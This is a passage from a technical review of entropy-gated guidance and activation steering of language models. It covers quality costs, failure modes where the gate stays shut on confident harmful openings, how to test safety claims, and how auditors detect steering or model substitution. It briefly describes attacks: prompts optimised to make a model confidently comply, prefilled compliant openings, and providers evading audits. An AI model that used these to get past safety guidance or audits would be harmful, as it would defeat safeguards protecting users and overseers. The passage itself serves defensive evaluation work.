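| Entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 | 0.84 | 54.0, 54.0 |
| Projection | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 0.89 | 57.1, 56.4 |
| Feedback | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 | 0.90 | 56.2, 55.6 |

Without steering, perplexity was 23.0 and diversity was 0.91. Steering every token raised perplexity to 41.2 and lowered diversity to 0.68, and both judges preferred the unsteered answers. The entropy gate did slightly better than the random gate throughout, but the differences in perplexity were smaller than the reported standard deviations. The ordering was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

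The projection and feedback gates preserved fluency much better and had larger effects on toxicity, so they are better however one weighs the two. That comparison measured fluency and toxicity on different prompts, but a smaller test measured both on the same ones. Steering half of Gemma's tokens at random reduced toxicity by 0.12 and raised perplexity from 8.4 to 9.8. The feedback gate reduced toxicity by 0.24 and raised perplexity only to 8.6.

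Steering towards fear reduced quality more. Dense steering won only 38% to 40% of comparisons, and the random and entropy gates lost more often than they won, even at a rate of 20%. Some of this loss comes from the choice of fear as the target, because a frightened answer to an ordinary request is usually worse.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

A fair comparison would adjust each method's strength until both change the behaviour by the same amount, then compare how much quality each one loses. Matching the strength per token favours the sparser method, because it applies less steering in total. The judge should also be unrelated to the guide, since a guide can learn to exploit the reward model used to train it.

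In two papers, Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma-2 2B towards fear and away from toxicity at the same strengths, which allows a rough comparison of sparse and dense steering at equal effect. Steering about half the tokens, chosen at random, gave 90% of the toxicity reduction from steering 87% of them, with only 40% of the perplexity increase. For fear, it gave 43% of the effect with 39% of the perplexity increase. Sparse steering seems to preserve quality when the effect levels off before the damage does, as with toxicity. When both grow together, it is little better than a weaker intervention.

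Zhu and Zhu come closest to meeting the criterion. They compared steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, with steering throughout the response. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting a mathematical answer. They tried several steering strengths for each duration so that they could compare general ability at similar levels of control. They measured ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, so that half of the comparison did not involve a judge that shared the guide's preferences.

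Short steering often kept much of the control of full steering while preserving more of the model's ability. On OLMo 3 7B, strengthening full steering made the model only slightly safer but considerably less accurate, while a stronger push at one token could partly replace a longer intervention. A brief push at the start influenced how the model formatted its final answer, even after a long stretch of reasoning. Full steering still achieved stronger control in some cases, and prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the formats. The strengths for ordinary steering were ten times apart (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), so the methods' effects were matched only approximately.

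This gate selects tokens by position, not entropy, so the result supports brief intervention more than intervention at uncertain tokens. The other studies each lack part of the comparison:

- Hu and colleagues' GPT-4o ratings came from an unrelated judge, but each rating covered both safety and quality, so it can't separate the effect from its cost.
- *Right Token, Right Time* used unrelated judges and matched the rate and strength, not the effect.
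- *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does compare ability at equal behavioural effect, but between models stored at different numerical precision, not between gates.

Selective steering should also be compared with prompting, because it may improve on dense steering and still be a worse choice than a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a range of activation steering methods on two models and found that none achieved a stronger effect than a prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

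### General ability

The measured effect of steering on general ability varies between studies and methods. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a trivia test typically changed by less than 5%. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), MMLU accuracy kept falling as steering towards the concept "evil" got stronger. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.3-70B. One method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score, while another lost 16 points when steering towards honesty.

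The second method lost so much because it steers tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. In this model, neutral tokens fell on that side too, so the method steered harmless text heavily. Selective steering preserves ability only if it leaves ordinary text alone, and the intervention rate on the target task doesn't measure that.

The choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement. *Steering Under Compression* relies mainly on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and calls MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, "dose-blind". A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so errors have little opportunity to build up. If steering had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer at each token, it would ruin 0.1% of one-token answers and 39% of 500-token solutions. Long reasoning is therefore a better test of what a gate preserves.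 On AIME, which requires long reasoning, dense guidance lowered scores for most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

Even multiple-choice tests can reveal damage from dense steering. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared steering only the last token of the prompt with steering every token. When the best baseline settings were applied to every token, the model answered MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses. The paper's own method caused only small side effects on the same test, so the steering direction matters as well as the number of tokens.

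### Memory and time

A gate reduces how often the guide runs, but the guide still has to be in memory. Hu and colleagues measured this on one H200 GPU, handling one request at a time. They compared best-of-N sampling with best-of-N combined with selective guidance, which needed fewer samples to reach the same quality.

| Model | Memory, best-of-N (GB) | Memory, combined (GB) | Time, best-of-N (s) | Time, combined (s) |
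|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2 | 8.9 | 58.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 19.7 | 85.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 14.6 | 51.5 | 2.7 |

The combination was 5 to 19 times as fast but needed slightly more than twice the memory, because the value model was as large as the language model. A smaller value model reduces the extra memory needed. For example, guiding Qwen3-14B with a 4-billion-parameter value model increases the number of parameters in memory by less than a third.

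The gated method is faster than best-of-N sampling but not faster than ordinary decoding, because even a gate that opens at 20% of tokens requires an average of two value-model evaluations per token. By contrast, Nudging's small helper model slowed the base model only a little.

Serving many users at once could reduce the savings. If a server generates eight responses in step and each needs the guide at 20% of its tokens, at least one needs it at 83% of steps, assuming the gates open independently. The other responses then have to wait, unless the server can schedule them separately.

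Activation steering avoids most of this overhead because it needs no second language model during generation. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that the projection gate adds about a millionth to the computation of a normal pass through the model. Steering fewer tokens therefore saves almost no time and is worth doing only if it produces better text.

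## When does guiding only uncertain tokens fail?

Guiding only uncertain tokens can fail because the gate opens where the choice of token makes no difference, because it stays shut where the model is confidently wrong, or because the guide scores tokens badly. Needless openings mostly waste computation. Confident errors matter more for safety, because even a perfect guide can't correct a token it doesn't score.

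### Opening where nothing is at stake

An entropy gate opens at many unimportant tokens. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. The researchers looked for planning phrases like "Let's try a different approach." They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Every token in the remaining phrases counted as a planning token.

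High-entropy tokens in this comparison are the top 30% by entropy, so tokens that are both uncertain and part of a plan make up less than 3% of the text. If a gate guided all of the top 30%, more than 90% of its interventions would fall outside planning phrases. Some of those could still matter. In the earlier example about the British head of state, the year in "The current year is 2021" determines the answer but isn't part of a planning phrase. The phrase list therefore understates how many uncertain tokens are worth guiding, though it's unclear by how much.

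The same study shows that more uncertainty doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for higher entropy at every token lowered its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 38.5% to 34.5%, mostly because of a 20-point drop on MATH500. The average rose to 42.2% with a method that favours planning tokens, making the update at those tokens 20% stronger in correct answers and 20% weaker in wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same method gained only 0.5 points over ordinary training. The main comparison doesn't include the same method applied to high-entropy tokens, so it doesn't show that planning tokens are the better target.

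When the gate opens at a token where the choice of word doesn't matter, an accurate guide does little harm to the text, because it gives interchangeable words the same value and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. These unnecessary interventions still waste computation. If the gate opens at 20% of the tokens in a 500-token response, the guide intervenes 100 times. If only ten of those interventions matter, a value model that scores ten candidates each time performs 900 unnecessary evaluations. If the guide is noisy, each unnecessary intervention can also introduce a mistake.

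*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem with a list of tokens to ignore. It presents a reinforcement learning method that generates answers as trees, starting new branches where the model is uncertain. Spaces, brackets and the symbols that format equations often have high entropy, but branching there rarely leads to a meaningfully different continuation, so the software never branches at a token on the list.

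Such a list takes almost no compute to apply, but it can exclude real forks, like the opening parenthesis that changed the answer to one of Bigelow and colleagues' word problems. TreeAdv applies its rule to the token the model wrote, so it would not branch there. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the list may need retuning for other decoding settings, and none of their three ablation experiments tests it separately.

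### Testing importance by resampling

A more reliable way to find out whether a token matters is to change it and see what happens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* does this for a task in which a model decides whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact:

1. Select the five positions with the highest entropy in a response.
2. At each position, try the three most likely alternatives to the token that the model wrote.
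3. Generate ten continuations from each alternative.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer.

This removes interchangeable pairs like "company" and "company's" and can keep choices such as "2023" or "2024". It takes up to 150 continuations per response, or about six million for each model on a test set of 40,000 pairs.

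However, the procedure doesn't measure how often the answer changes when the original token stays in place. Suppose the model's final answer is a coin toss regardless of what it writes at that position. Ten continuations from any alternative token then have a 38% chance of giving a different answer at least six times, so with three alternatives the position passes the test 76% of the time. Resampling from the original token as a control would reveal this and take a third more computation.

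In their Forking Paths analysis, Bigelow and colleagues test every position, not just the most uncertain ones. They use the 30 continuations from each plausible token $w$ at position $t$ to estimate $o_{t,w}$, the distribution of final answers, and average these distributions using the tokens' probabilities:

$$o_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

If $o_t$ changes abruptly from one position to the next, the model has just written a forking token. A statistical test separates abrupt changes from gradual ones. If $o_{t,w}$ differs greatly from the distribution for the token the model wrote, then writing $w$ instead would have led to different outcomes.

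In an analysis of 30 responses from each of seven tasks, the share with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for coin-flip puzzles and 7% for short stories to 43% for MMLU and 63% for joining the last letters of names. Many responses had no abrupt change, but a gate that opens at a fixed share of tokens would intervene in them anyway.

The alternatives the model didn't choose look more important. Even in the coin-flip puzzles, the average chance of finishing a response without drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome was only 20%. Across the seven tasks, it ranged from 13% to 33%. The risk at most positions was small, but it added up over a response. These estimates are noisy, partly because the analysis weights each continuation by its probability even though sampling already favours probable continuations. A few very likely continuations can therefore outweigh the rest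 of the 30.

At GPT-3.5's price, the analysis cost about $2 per response and roughly $500 for the whole study. A developer could afford to use it to check a gate on a few hundred responses, but not to run it during generation to decide when to intervene.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate $o_t$ with less compute than resampling. They trained linear probes, which predict from a weighted sum of a model's activations, on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On ten multiple-choice mathematics problems, the best probe's predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.11 from the resampled distributions, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. A probe using a different model's hidden states on the same text reached 0.19, so the original model's activations seem to contain information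 about the outcome that the text alone doesn't reveal.

Running such a probe takes very little compute, but training it requires the resampled distributions, which take a lot of compute to produce. Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out token positions, so their results don't show that a probe would work on unfamiliar problems.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can be split evenly between two answers for a hundred tokens without any of those tokens deciding between them. To find the tokens that do, a gate would need the variance of the predicted outcome across the candidates for the next token. Computing that means evaluating each candidate, which is the work a gate is supposed to avoid. Entropy is a poor measure of importance, but it can be computed directly from the prediction the model already makes at each token.

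### Staying shut where the model is confidently wrong

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "Sure" as the first token of its reply and 0.02 to "Sorry". The entropy is 0.098 nats. Even if the remaining 2% were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the entropy would be only 0.33 nats. Neither Hu and colleagues' method nor Nudging would steer this token, so the model would write "Sure" 98 times out of 100.

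Guidance could have changed the outcome, since a 10-point advantage in value would have raised the probability of "Sorry" from 2% to 99.8%. The same problem arises with a false date or name, because entropy measures how certain the model is, not whether it is right.

By the earlier averaging argument, writing "Sure" can reduce the chance of a good outcome by at most two percentage points, so the main cause of a bad outcome must usually come before it. That cause could be an uncertain token earlier in the response, where the gate had a chance to open, or it could be the prompt, in which case the gate may never have had a chance to open.

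In one of Bigelow and colleagues' examples, an uncertain choice led to a confident error. GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972, to answer a question about a film. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia" and went on to name Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer, and the model credited her with a film she hadn't appeared in. Guidance at "Mia" could have prevented the error if the guide could identify the right actress, but a few tokens later it would have had to overcome the model's strong preference for Mia Sara.

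Activation steering has the same problem. Zur and colleagues tried to steer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards "3% profit", the correct answer to a problem about buying and selling a book. They started steering at different positions and continued to the end of the response. Steering worked fairly well if it started before the model wrote "loss", but its success rate dropped to nearly zero if it started after that. Across positions, the success rate correlated moderately (0.57, on logarithmic scales) with the unsteered model's chance of giving the target answer.

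This evidence concerns uncertainty over the final answer, not token entropy. The study covered only four examples, and starting earlier also meant steering more tokens. Still, the results suggest that steering is much less useful when it starts after the model has settled on an answer.

In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's responses after a certain number of tokens and let the same model continue from there. Accuracy fell sharply, which they take as a sign that late changes of direction are error-prone. But something else in the procedure probably caused the drop, because continuing a model's own text with the same model and settings samples from the same distribution and so shouldn't change average accuracy.

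Guiding only uncertain tokens can still work after the model confidently starts a bad answer. In Lin and Zhang's test, which prefilled compliant openings, entropy-gated guidance prevented about half of the harmful answers because the model became uncertain again later.

The resampling tests are also unlikely to find confident errors. Forking Paths analysis tries only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, so it would skip "Sorry" in the example above. The test in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* starts from the five most uncertain positions. A developer who used either test to validate an entropy gate could conclude that the gate catches nearly every fork when it catches only the uncertain ones.

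A lower threshold would catch more of these failures, but sometimes only by guiding much of the text. Ko and colleagues' threshold of 0.056 nats would catch the case where "Sure" has a probability of 98%, and would still skip most tokens. If the probability were 99.9%, the entropy would be 0.008 nats. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues recorded from Qwen3-8B had an entropy below 0.01, so catching this case would mean guiding roughly half of the tokens or more. A lower threshold also lets the guide's mistakes affect more tokens that the model had confidently got right.

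Another option is to guide the first 20 tokens of every reply regardless of entropy, and to use the entropy gate after that. In a 500-token response, this adds at most 4 percentage points to the intervention rate, and it covers the words that usually determine whether the model refuses or complies. It does not help with a confident factual error in the middle of an answer.

A separate detector could also trigger guidance. InferAligner, which Gan, Li and Luo (2026) describe in *To Intervene or Not*, steers a model's activations whenever it detects a harmful request, whether or not the model is uncertain. The protection then depends on the detector's accuracy. Further training can also overturn confident predictions, as reinforcement learning with DAPO did, but it requires access to the weights and loses guidance's main advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

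### Thresholds set on base models

Alignment training makes a model's predictions more certain, so an entropy threshold that works on a base model may rarely trigger guidance on its aligned version. Yang and colleagues found that alignment training typically reduces the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, by a factor of two to five. The reduction can be much larger at the start of a response, where a threshold of 1 nat might trigger guidance on most words in the base model but very few in the aligned one.

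Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can both lower a model's entropy, and their relative effects vary between models. In one series of models that wrote short stories, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 4.05 before alignment training, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, and 2.17 after further training on human preferences. These are average entropies of about 1.40, 0.85 and 0.77 nats, so the average falls below the 1-nat threshold during supervised fine-tuning. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, however, preference training reduced the branching factor more than fine-tuning did. No standard correction converts a base model's threshold into one for its aligned version.

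The sampling settings used to compute entropy also matter. Yang and colleagues usually sampled at a temperature of 1 and kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability. A prediction with 98% on one token then has zero entropy, because only that token is kept. At a temperature of 0.6, the difference in branching factor between base and aligned models nearly disappeared on science and mathematics questions (1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its instruction-trained version).

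Cao and colleagues compute entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each, the full entropy is 2.15 nats but their estimate is 1.18. The estimate is below TreeAdv's initial threshold of 1.4, so the position wouldn't qualify for a branch.

An aligned model that is 98% sure it should refuse a dangerous request doesn't need a guide, but some prompts may make it equally sure that it should comply. Hu and colleagues found that harmful prompts raised the entropy of their base models on average, though a minority of prompts could have had the opposite effect. They also report that selective guidance improved models that already had alignment training, though less than it improved base models, so some uncertain tokens where guidance helps must remain after alignment.

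The surrounding text can change the entropy too. Yang and colleagues replaced part of a model's earlier output with random tokens, and the branching factor rose sharply before falling again as the model continued. In a simulated agent task, telling the model that part of the plan had failed also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily aligned models. How often a deployed gate intervenes would therefore depend on what users and tools send to the model.

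One remedy is to reset the threshold for each model, using text that the model writes under its real settings. Recording entropies for a few thousand responses takes little compute, and a developer could then choose the threshold that gives the intended intervention rate. But matching the rate doesn't ensure that the selection is equally good, because the most uncertain 20% of tokens in a very confident model may include many that are nearly certain. In the experiments with error prompts on AIME, a threshold of 1 nat gave DeepSeek-R1-7B an intervention rate 15 times as high as Ling-mini-2.0's. Ling-mini would have needed a threshold below 0.1 nats to match DeepSeek's rate.

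### When the guide is wrong

Guidance, whether good or bad, has the most influence at uncertain tokens, because the base model's probabilities don't strongly favor any one token there. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their value model can inherit biases and noise from the reward model that supplied its training scores.

Gan and colleagues studied bad guides in a simplified version of Nudging with a threshold of 0.4. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, science, truthfulness and safety. The results depended heavily on which model guided which. When a small Qwen model guided a larger one, the larger model did worse on all six benchmarks than it did without guidance. Qwen guides had mixed results with models from other families, while Llama and Gemma guides were generally more successful.

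Guiding may have failed on Qwen because Qwen3 base models already follow instructions well, so a small guide has little to add and its mistakes count for more. Gan and colleagues considered a different explanation, that the two models' vocabularies might not match. They found no significant correlation between performance and how often the guide's token was among the base model's 50 most likely ones. But with only nine pairs of models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Gan and colleagues' version also inserts single tokens, although Fei and colleagues had found that whole words work better.

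Pairs of base and guide models with higher intervention rates tended to perform worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues conclude that intervention generally degrades performance above a rate of roughly 20%. They explain that a bad token from the guide makes the base model uncertain again, which triggers more bad interventions. In their illustration, a guide that writes "+" instead of "−" intervenes at 28% of tokens, compared with 12% for a reliable guide.

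If that explanation is right, the high intervention rate results from bad advice rather than causing the failure, as they say. The choice of guide can affect both the intervention rate and the accuracy. On the full set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9b scored 50% with a Qwen guide that intervened at 23.5% of tokens, and 59% with a Llama guide that intervened at 10.0%. The base model, threshold and problems were the same, but the guides differed in more than their intervention rates. Hard problems could also cause both more uncertainty and more wrong answers, regardless of the guide.

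Testing whether intervening less would help requires changing the intervention rate while keeping the pair of models fixed. Gan and colleagues did this by rejecting all guidance once the rate passed 15%. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 school mathematics problems, with approximate intervention rates for Nudging. BlendIn is Gan and colleagues' method.

| Guide and base model | Intervention rate (%) | Base alone | Nudging | Nudging with 15% cap | BlendIn |
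|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 22 | 11 | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 23 | 32 | 54 | 46 | 56 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 15 | 11 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 10 | 32 | 67 | 58 | 67 |

The cap lowered accuracy for all four pairs. The two Qwen-guided pairs, with intervention rates above 20%, performed worse than the other pairs but still much better than the base model alone. The cap is an imperfect test because it removes guidance late in a response, when the small model may be needed to end the answer properly. It also affected the Llama-guided pair, whose average rate was below 15%, probably because uncertain tokens are concentrated near the start and push the running rate over the limit early.

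BlendIn keeps the gate but mixes the two models' predictions instead of simply accepting the guide's token. If $\hat p_b$ and $\hat p_g$ are the highest probabilities that the base model and the guide give to any token, and $w_g$ is the guide's first choice, the weight on the guide is

$$\alpha = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\hat p_g}{\hat p_b + \hat p_g} + 0.1\,P_b(w_g)\right)$$

The software then picks the token with the highest probability under

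$$P_{\text{blend}}(w) = \alpha P_g(w) + (1-\alpha)P_b(w)$$

Suppose the base model gives "add" 0.3 and "subtract" 0.2, while the guide gives "add" 0.1 and "subtract" 0.6. The weight on the guide is 0.667 + 0.02, or about 0.69. The blended probabilities are about 0.16 for "add" and 0.47 for "subtract", so the guide's choice becomes the most likely token.

This formula weights the guide by its confidence, so it doesn't protect against a guide that is confidently wrong. The gate opens only when $\hat p_b$ is below 0.4. If the two models share a vocabulary, the formula implies that the guide's first choice is then always selected when its probability exceeds about 0.63, whatever token the base model ranks first. BlendIn can therefore reject the guide's first choice only when its probability is lower than that. Otherwise, BlendIn makes the same choice as Nudging.

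That may be why the gains are small. The largest improvement Gan and colleagues highlight, 50%, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct responses out of 100 on a safety benchmark. On the full test sets, three pairs of models improved by 0 to 2 percentage points on three benchmarks, well within the margins of error.

The reported scores are also inconsistent. With a Qwen guide and BlendIn's default settings, Llama scored 29% on the full school mathematics test in one table and 12% in another. The second table varied the gate's threshold, and Llama scored best on all three benchmarks at the highest setting, which intervenes most often. This is further evidence that intervening more does not always do harm, but it is weak because the scores are inconsistent.

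Simpler filters did worse. Gan and colleagues tried accepting the guide's token only if the base model also ranked it highly and the guide was more confident than the base model. When Gemma guided Gemma, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 66% to 41%. This kind of filter rejects the guide's token where the models disagree most, which is sometimes where guidance is most needed.

BlendIn requires the full predictions of both models, or at least their 100 most likely tokens, and it can blend only the tokens they share if the models come from different families. Gan and colleagues recommend tuning the weight and threshold for each task on 100 examples, which takes about half an hour. With accuracy near 50%, a score from 100 examples has a standard error of 5 points, which is larger than the improvements they found on the full tests, so the tuning could easily select a setting that scored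 well by chance. Comparing guides would be a better use of a developer's time, because the differences between them are often tens of points.

### What a safety claim would need to test

An average safety score doesn't show which of these failures remain. When a guided model produces a harmful answer, the gate may not have activated the guide, the guide may have favored the harmful token, or the guide may have favored a safe token too weakly to change the choice. Each failure has a different remedy, so for every harmful answer a developer would need to record the entropy and the guide's top token at each position, then resample from those positions to find where the continuations became consistently harmful.

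Running dense guidance on the same prompts would help separate the causes. If it prevents a harmful answer that selective guidance allows, the problem is probably the gate. Either result could be luck, so the comparison needs several samples per prompt. If both methods fail, the guide is the first thing to check. The comparison takes more compute than selective guidance alone, but a developer needs it only for testing.

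The tests should also force in unlikely tokens at confident positions, since the usual resampling methods skip them. This takes a lot of compute. In a 1,000-token response with 800 confident positions, testing one alternative at each position, with 30 continuations per alternative, requires 24,000 continuations. At an average of 500 tokens each, that is 12 million tokens, about twelve times the compute of an ordinary Forking Paths analysis. A developer could reduce the total by testing only the opening words and a random sample of later positions.

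Testing an entropy gate on ordinary harmful prompts isn't enough, because an attacker can search for prompts that make the model confident as it starts to comply. The test set should also include prompts optimised against the gate and replies with a compliant opening already filled in. Tests should use the same model, temperature and entropy calculation as the deployed system, because a threshold validated on a base model is weak evidence that it will work on the aligned version.

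The number of prompts also limits the claim. Hu and colleagues' safety benchmark has 330 harmful instructions. If a guided model handled all of them safely, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure, and the result still wouldn't cover kinds of attack that the test left out.

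## Can selective intervention be detected?

How easily an auditor can detect selective intervention depends on what information they have. With both the base model's and the guided model's probabilities, they can often recognise guided text from one long response. With only the text, they may need hundreds of responses, and finding a difference doesn't show what caused it. Research on text watermarks, which are designed to be detected, shows that checking only the uncertain tokens can make detection much easier. Models rarely report activation steering unless trained to, but trained models can report most of it. None of the studies of steering detection described below used an entropy gate.

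### Comparing two sets of probabilities

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a response came from the base model $p$ or the guided model $q$. The auditor can run both on the text and add up the logarithms of their probability ratios:

$$\Lambda = \sum_t \ln\frac{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the text was guided. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more guided text.

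In guided text, the average log-ratio at a position is $\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, which is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$. The expected evidence in a response therefore equals its total drift from the base model. For example, if guidance raises the probability of one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 73%, writing that token adds 0.38 to $\Lambda$ and writing the other subtracts 0.62. The average change is 0.111 nats in guided text and −0.120 in unguided text.

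One such token provides almost no evidence of guidance, but the evidence accumulates over many tokens. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response with guidance at 200 even choices, $\Lambda$ averages 22 in guided text and −24 in unguided text, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7. A threshold of zero would misclassify fewer than one response in 1,000 of either kind.

If the gate stayed closed at the other 800 positions, the two models have identical distributions there, so the log-ratios are zero and skipping those positions doesn't improve the exact test. Skipping them helps when the auditor doesn't know $q$ and has to use a cruder measure that picks up noise from every token. If a fifth of the tokens carry all the signal but every token adds equal noise, leaving out the rest improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, so the auditor needs only a fifth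 as much text.

This works only if the auditor skips the right tokens. If guidance also overturned confident predictions, skipping those tokens would discard the strongest evidence, since a single token that guidance raised from 1% to above 99% contributes about 4.6 nats. Small differences at uncertain tokens don't prove guidance, because Yu and colleagues' measurements imply that rounding differences between two programs running the same model also change the probabilities most at those tokens.

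Some providers return log-probabilities along with the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which examines ways to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one, reports that log-probabilities offer stronger guarantees than statistical tests on the text. But outside auditors seldom know which guide a provider uses. A provider that wants others to check its guidance could publish the guide, the gate and the strength, which together determine $q$.

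### Auditing from text alone

An auditor who can't see token probabilities can compare samples instead. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected responses to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two responses by counting the positions where both have the same token. Their test statistic is the average similarity within the provider's set, plus the average within the trusted set, minus twice the average between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the statistic is zero on average, and they used simulations to estimate how large it could be by chance.

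With 25 prompts, an average of ten responses to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against models that had a watermark or stored their weights at lower precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial Llama endpoints in summer 2024 for less than $1 each, and the test flagged 11.

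Of these changes, the watermark is the most similar to guided decoding because it adds a constant to the logits of selected tokens. Gao and colleagues applied it at every position and didn't test selective guidance. Selective guidance would probably take more samples to detect because it changes fewer choices. A positive result doesn't distinguish guidance from a watermark, fine-tuning or a software error.

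A negative result applies only to the prompts in the audit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on resellers of well-known models and warns that passing it doesn't certify that a reseller serves the model faithfully. This matters especially for selective intervention, because Hu and colleagues' gate opens more often on harmful prompts and InferAligner steers only when it detects a harmful request. An audit that uses encyclopedia passages could miss either. *Real Money, Fake Models* included harmful requests as well as science and mathematics problems.

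*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses a different weakness: a dishonest provider might recognise unusual audit questions and send them to the genuine model. Its test ranks the provider's response to each prompt among responses from a local copy of the genuine model. If the provider is running the same model, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven distribution of ranks suggests that the models differ.

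Honest providers also change a model's output, for example by choosing a temperature, penalising repeated words or adding a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this:

1. The auditor runs the advertised model on each response and measures how much more surprising the tokens are than their entropies predict.
2. The software finds the temperature at which these scores average out to about zero over all the responses.
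3. It counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. It compares the count with the counts from a range of legitimate settings.

With 200 requests, the test in *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the main tests with short responses, the two older methods never detected the substitution once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. But when one provider's version of an older Qwen model answered one request in ten, *API-TAIL*'s test detected it 71% of the time with short responses and never with longer ones, even with 400 requests.

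This test is probably a poor fit for selective guidance. Guidance that affects every response shifts all the scores together, and the temperature adjustment may absorb much of that shift. Surprisal is also a weak signal at uncertain tokens. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, both have a surprisal of ln 2, so the score is the same however strongly guidance favours one of them.

An auditor who suspects a particular kind of steering could instead score both sets of responses for that behaviour. Gao and colleagues' framework allows this because the auditor chooses which features of the responses to compare. A test based on such a narrow feature can detect a change in that behaviour but will miss other changes.

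### Watermarks

A watermark is a deliberate bias in word choice that someone with a secret key can detect. In the green-list method, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each position. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logits of the green tokens. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens without running the language model.

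If the green list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and a text of $N$ tokens has $N_G$ green ones, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{N_G-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

For text without the watermark, $z$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2, a value that roughly one unwatermarked text in 100,000 would reach by chance.

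Tokens the model is confident about carry little of this signal because the bias rarely changes them. Suppose the bias is $\delta = 2$ and each token has an even chance of being on the green list. When two tokens are equally likely, the model writes a green token 69% of the time. When their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it does so 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark.

In a text with 100 even choices and 400 such confident tokens, $z$ averages about 2.3 if the detector counts every token, but 3.8 if it counts only the even choices. Counting every token lowers $z$ because the confident tokens contribute most of the noise but only about a quarter of the extra green tokens.

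*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in SWEET, which applies the bias only above an entropy threshold and counts only those tokens during detection. Lee and colleagues designed it for code, in which most tokens are predictable and one wrong token can break a program. The table compares SWEET with an ordinary green-list watermark on three sets of Python problems. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best detection while lowering the share of problems solved by about a tenth. The detection rates are for a false-positive rate below 5%.

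| Benchmark | Solved without watermark (%) | Solved, ordinary watermark (%) | Detected, ordinary watermark (%) | Solved, SWEET (%) | Detected, SWEET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4 | 29.6 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 83.5 |
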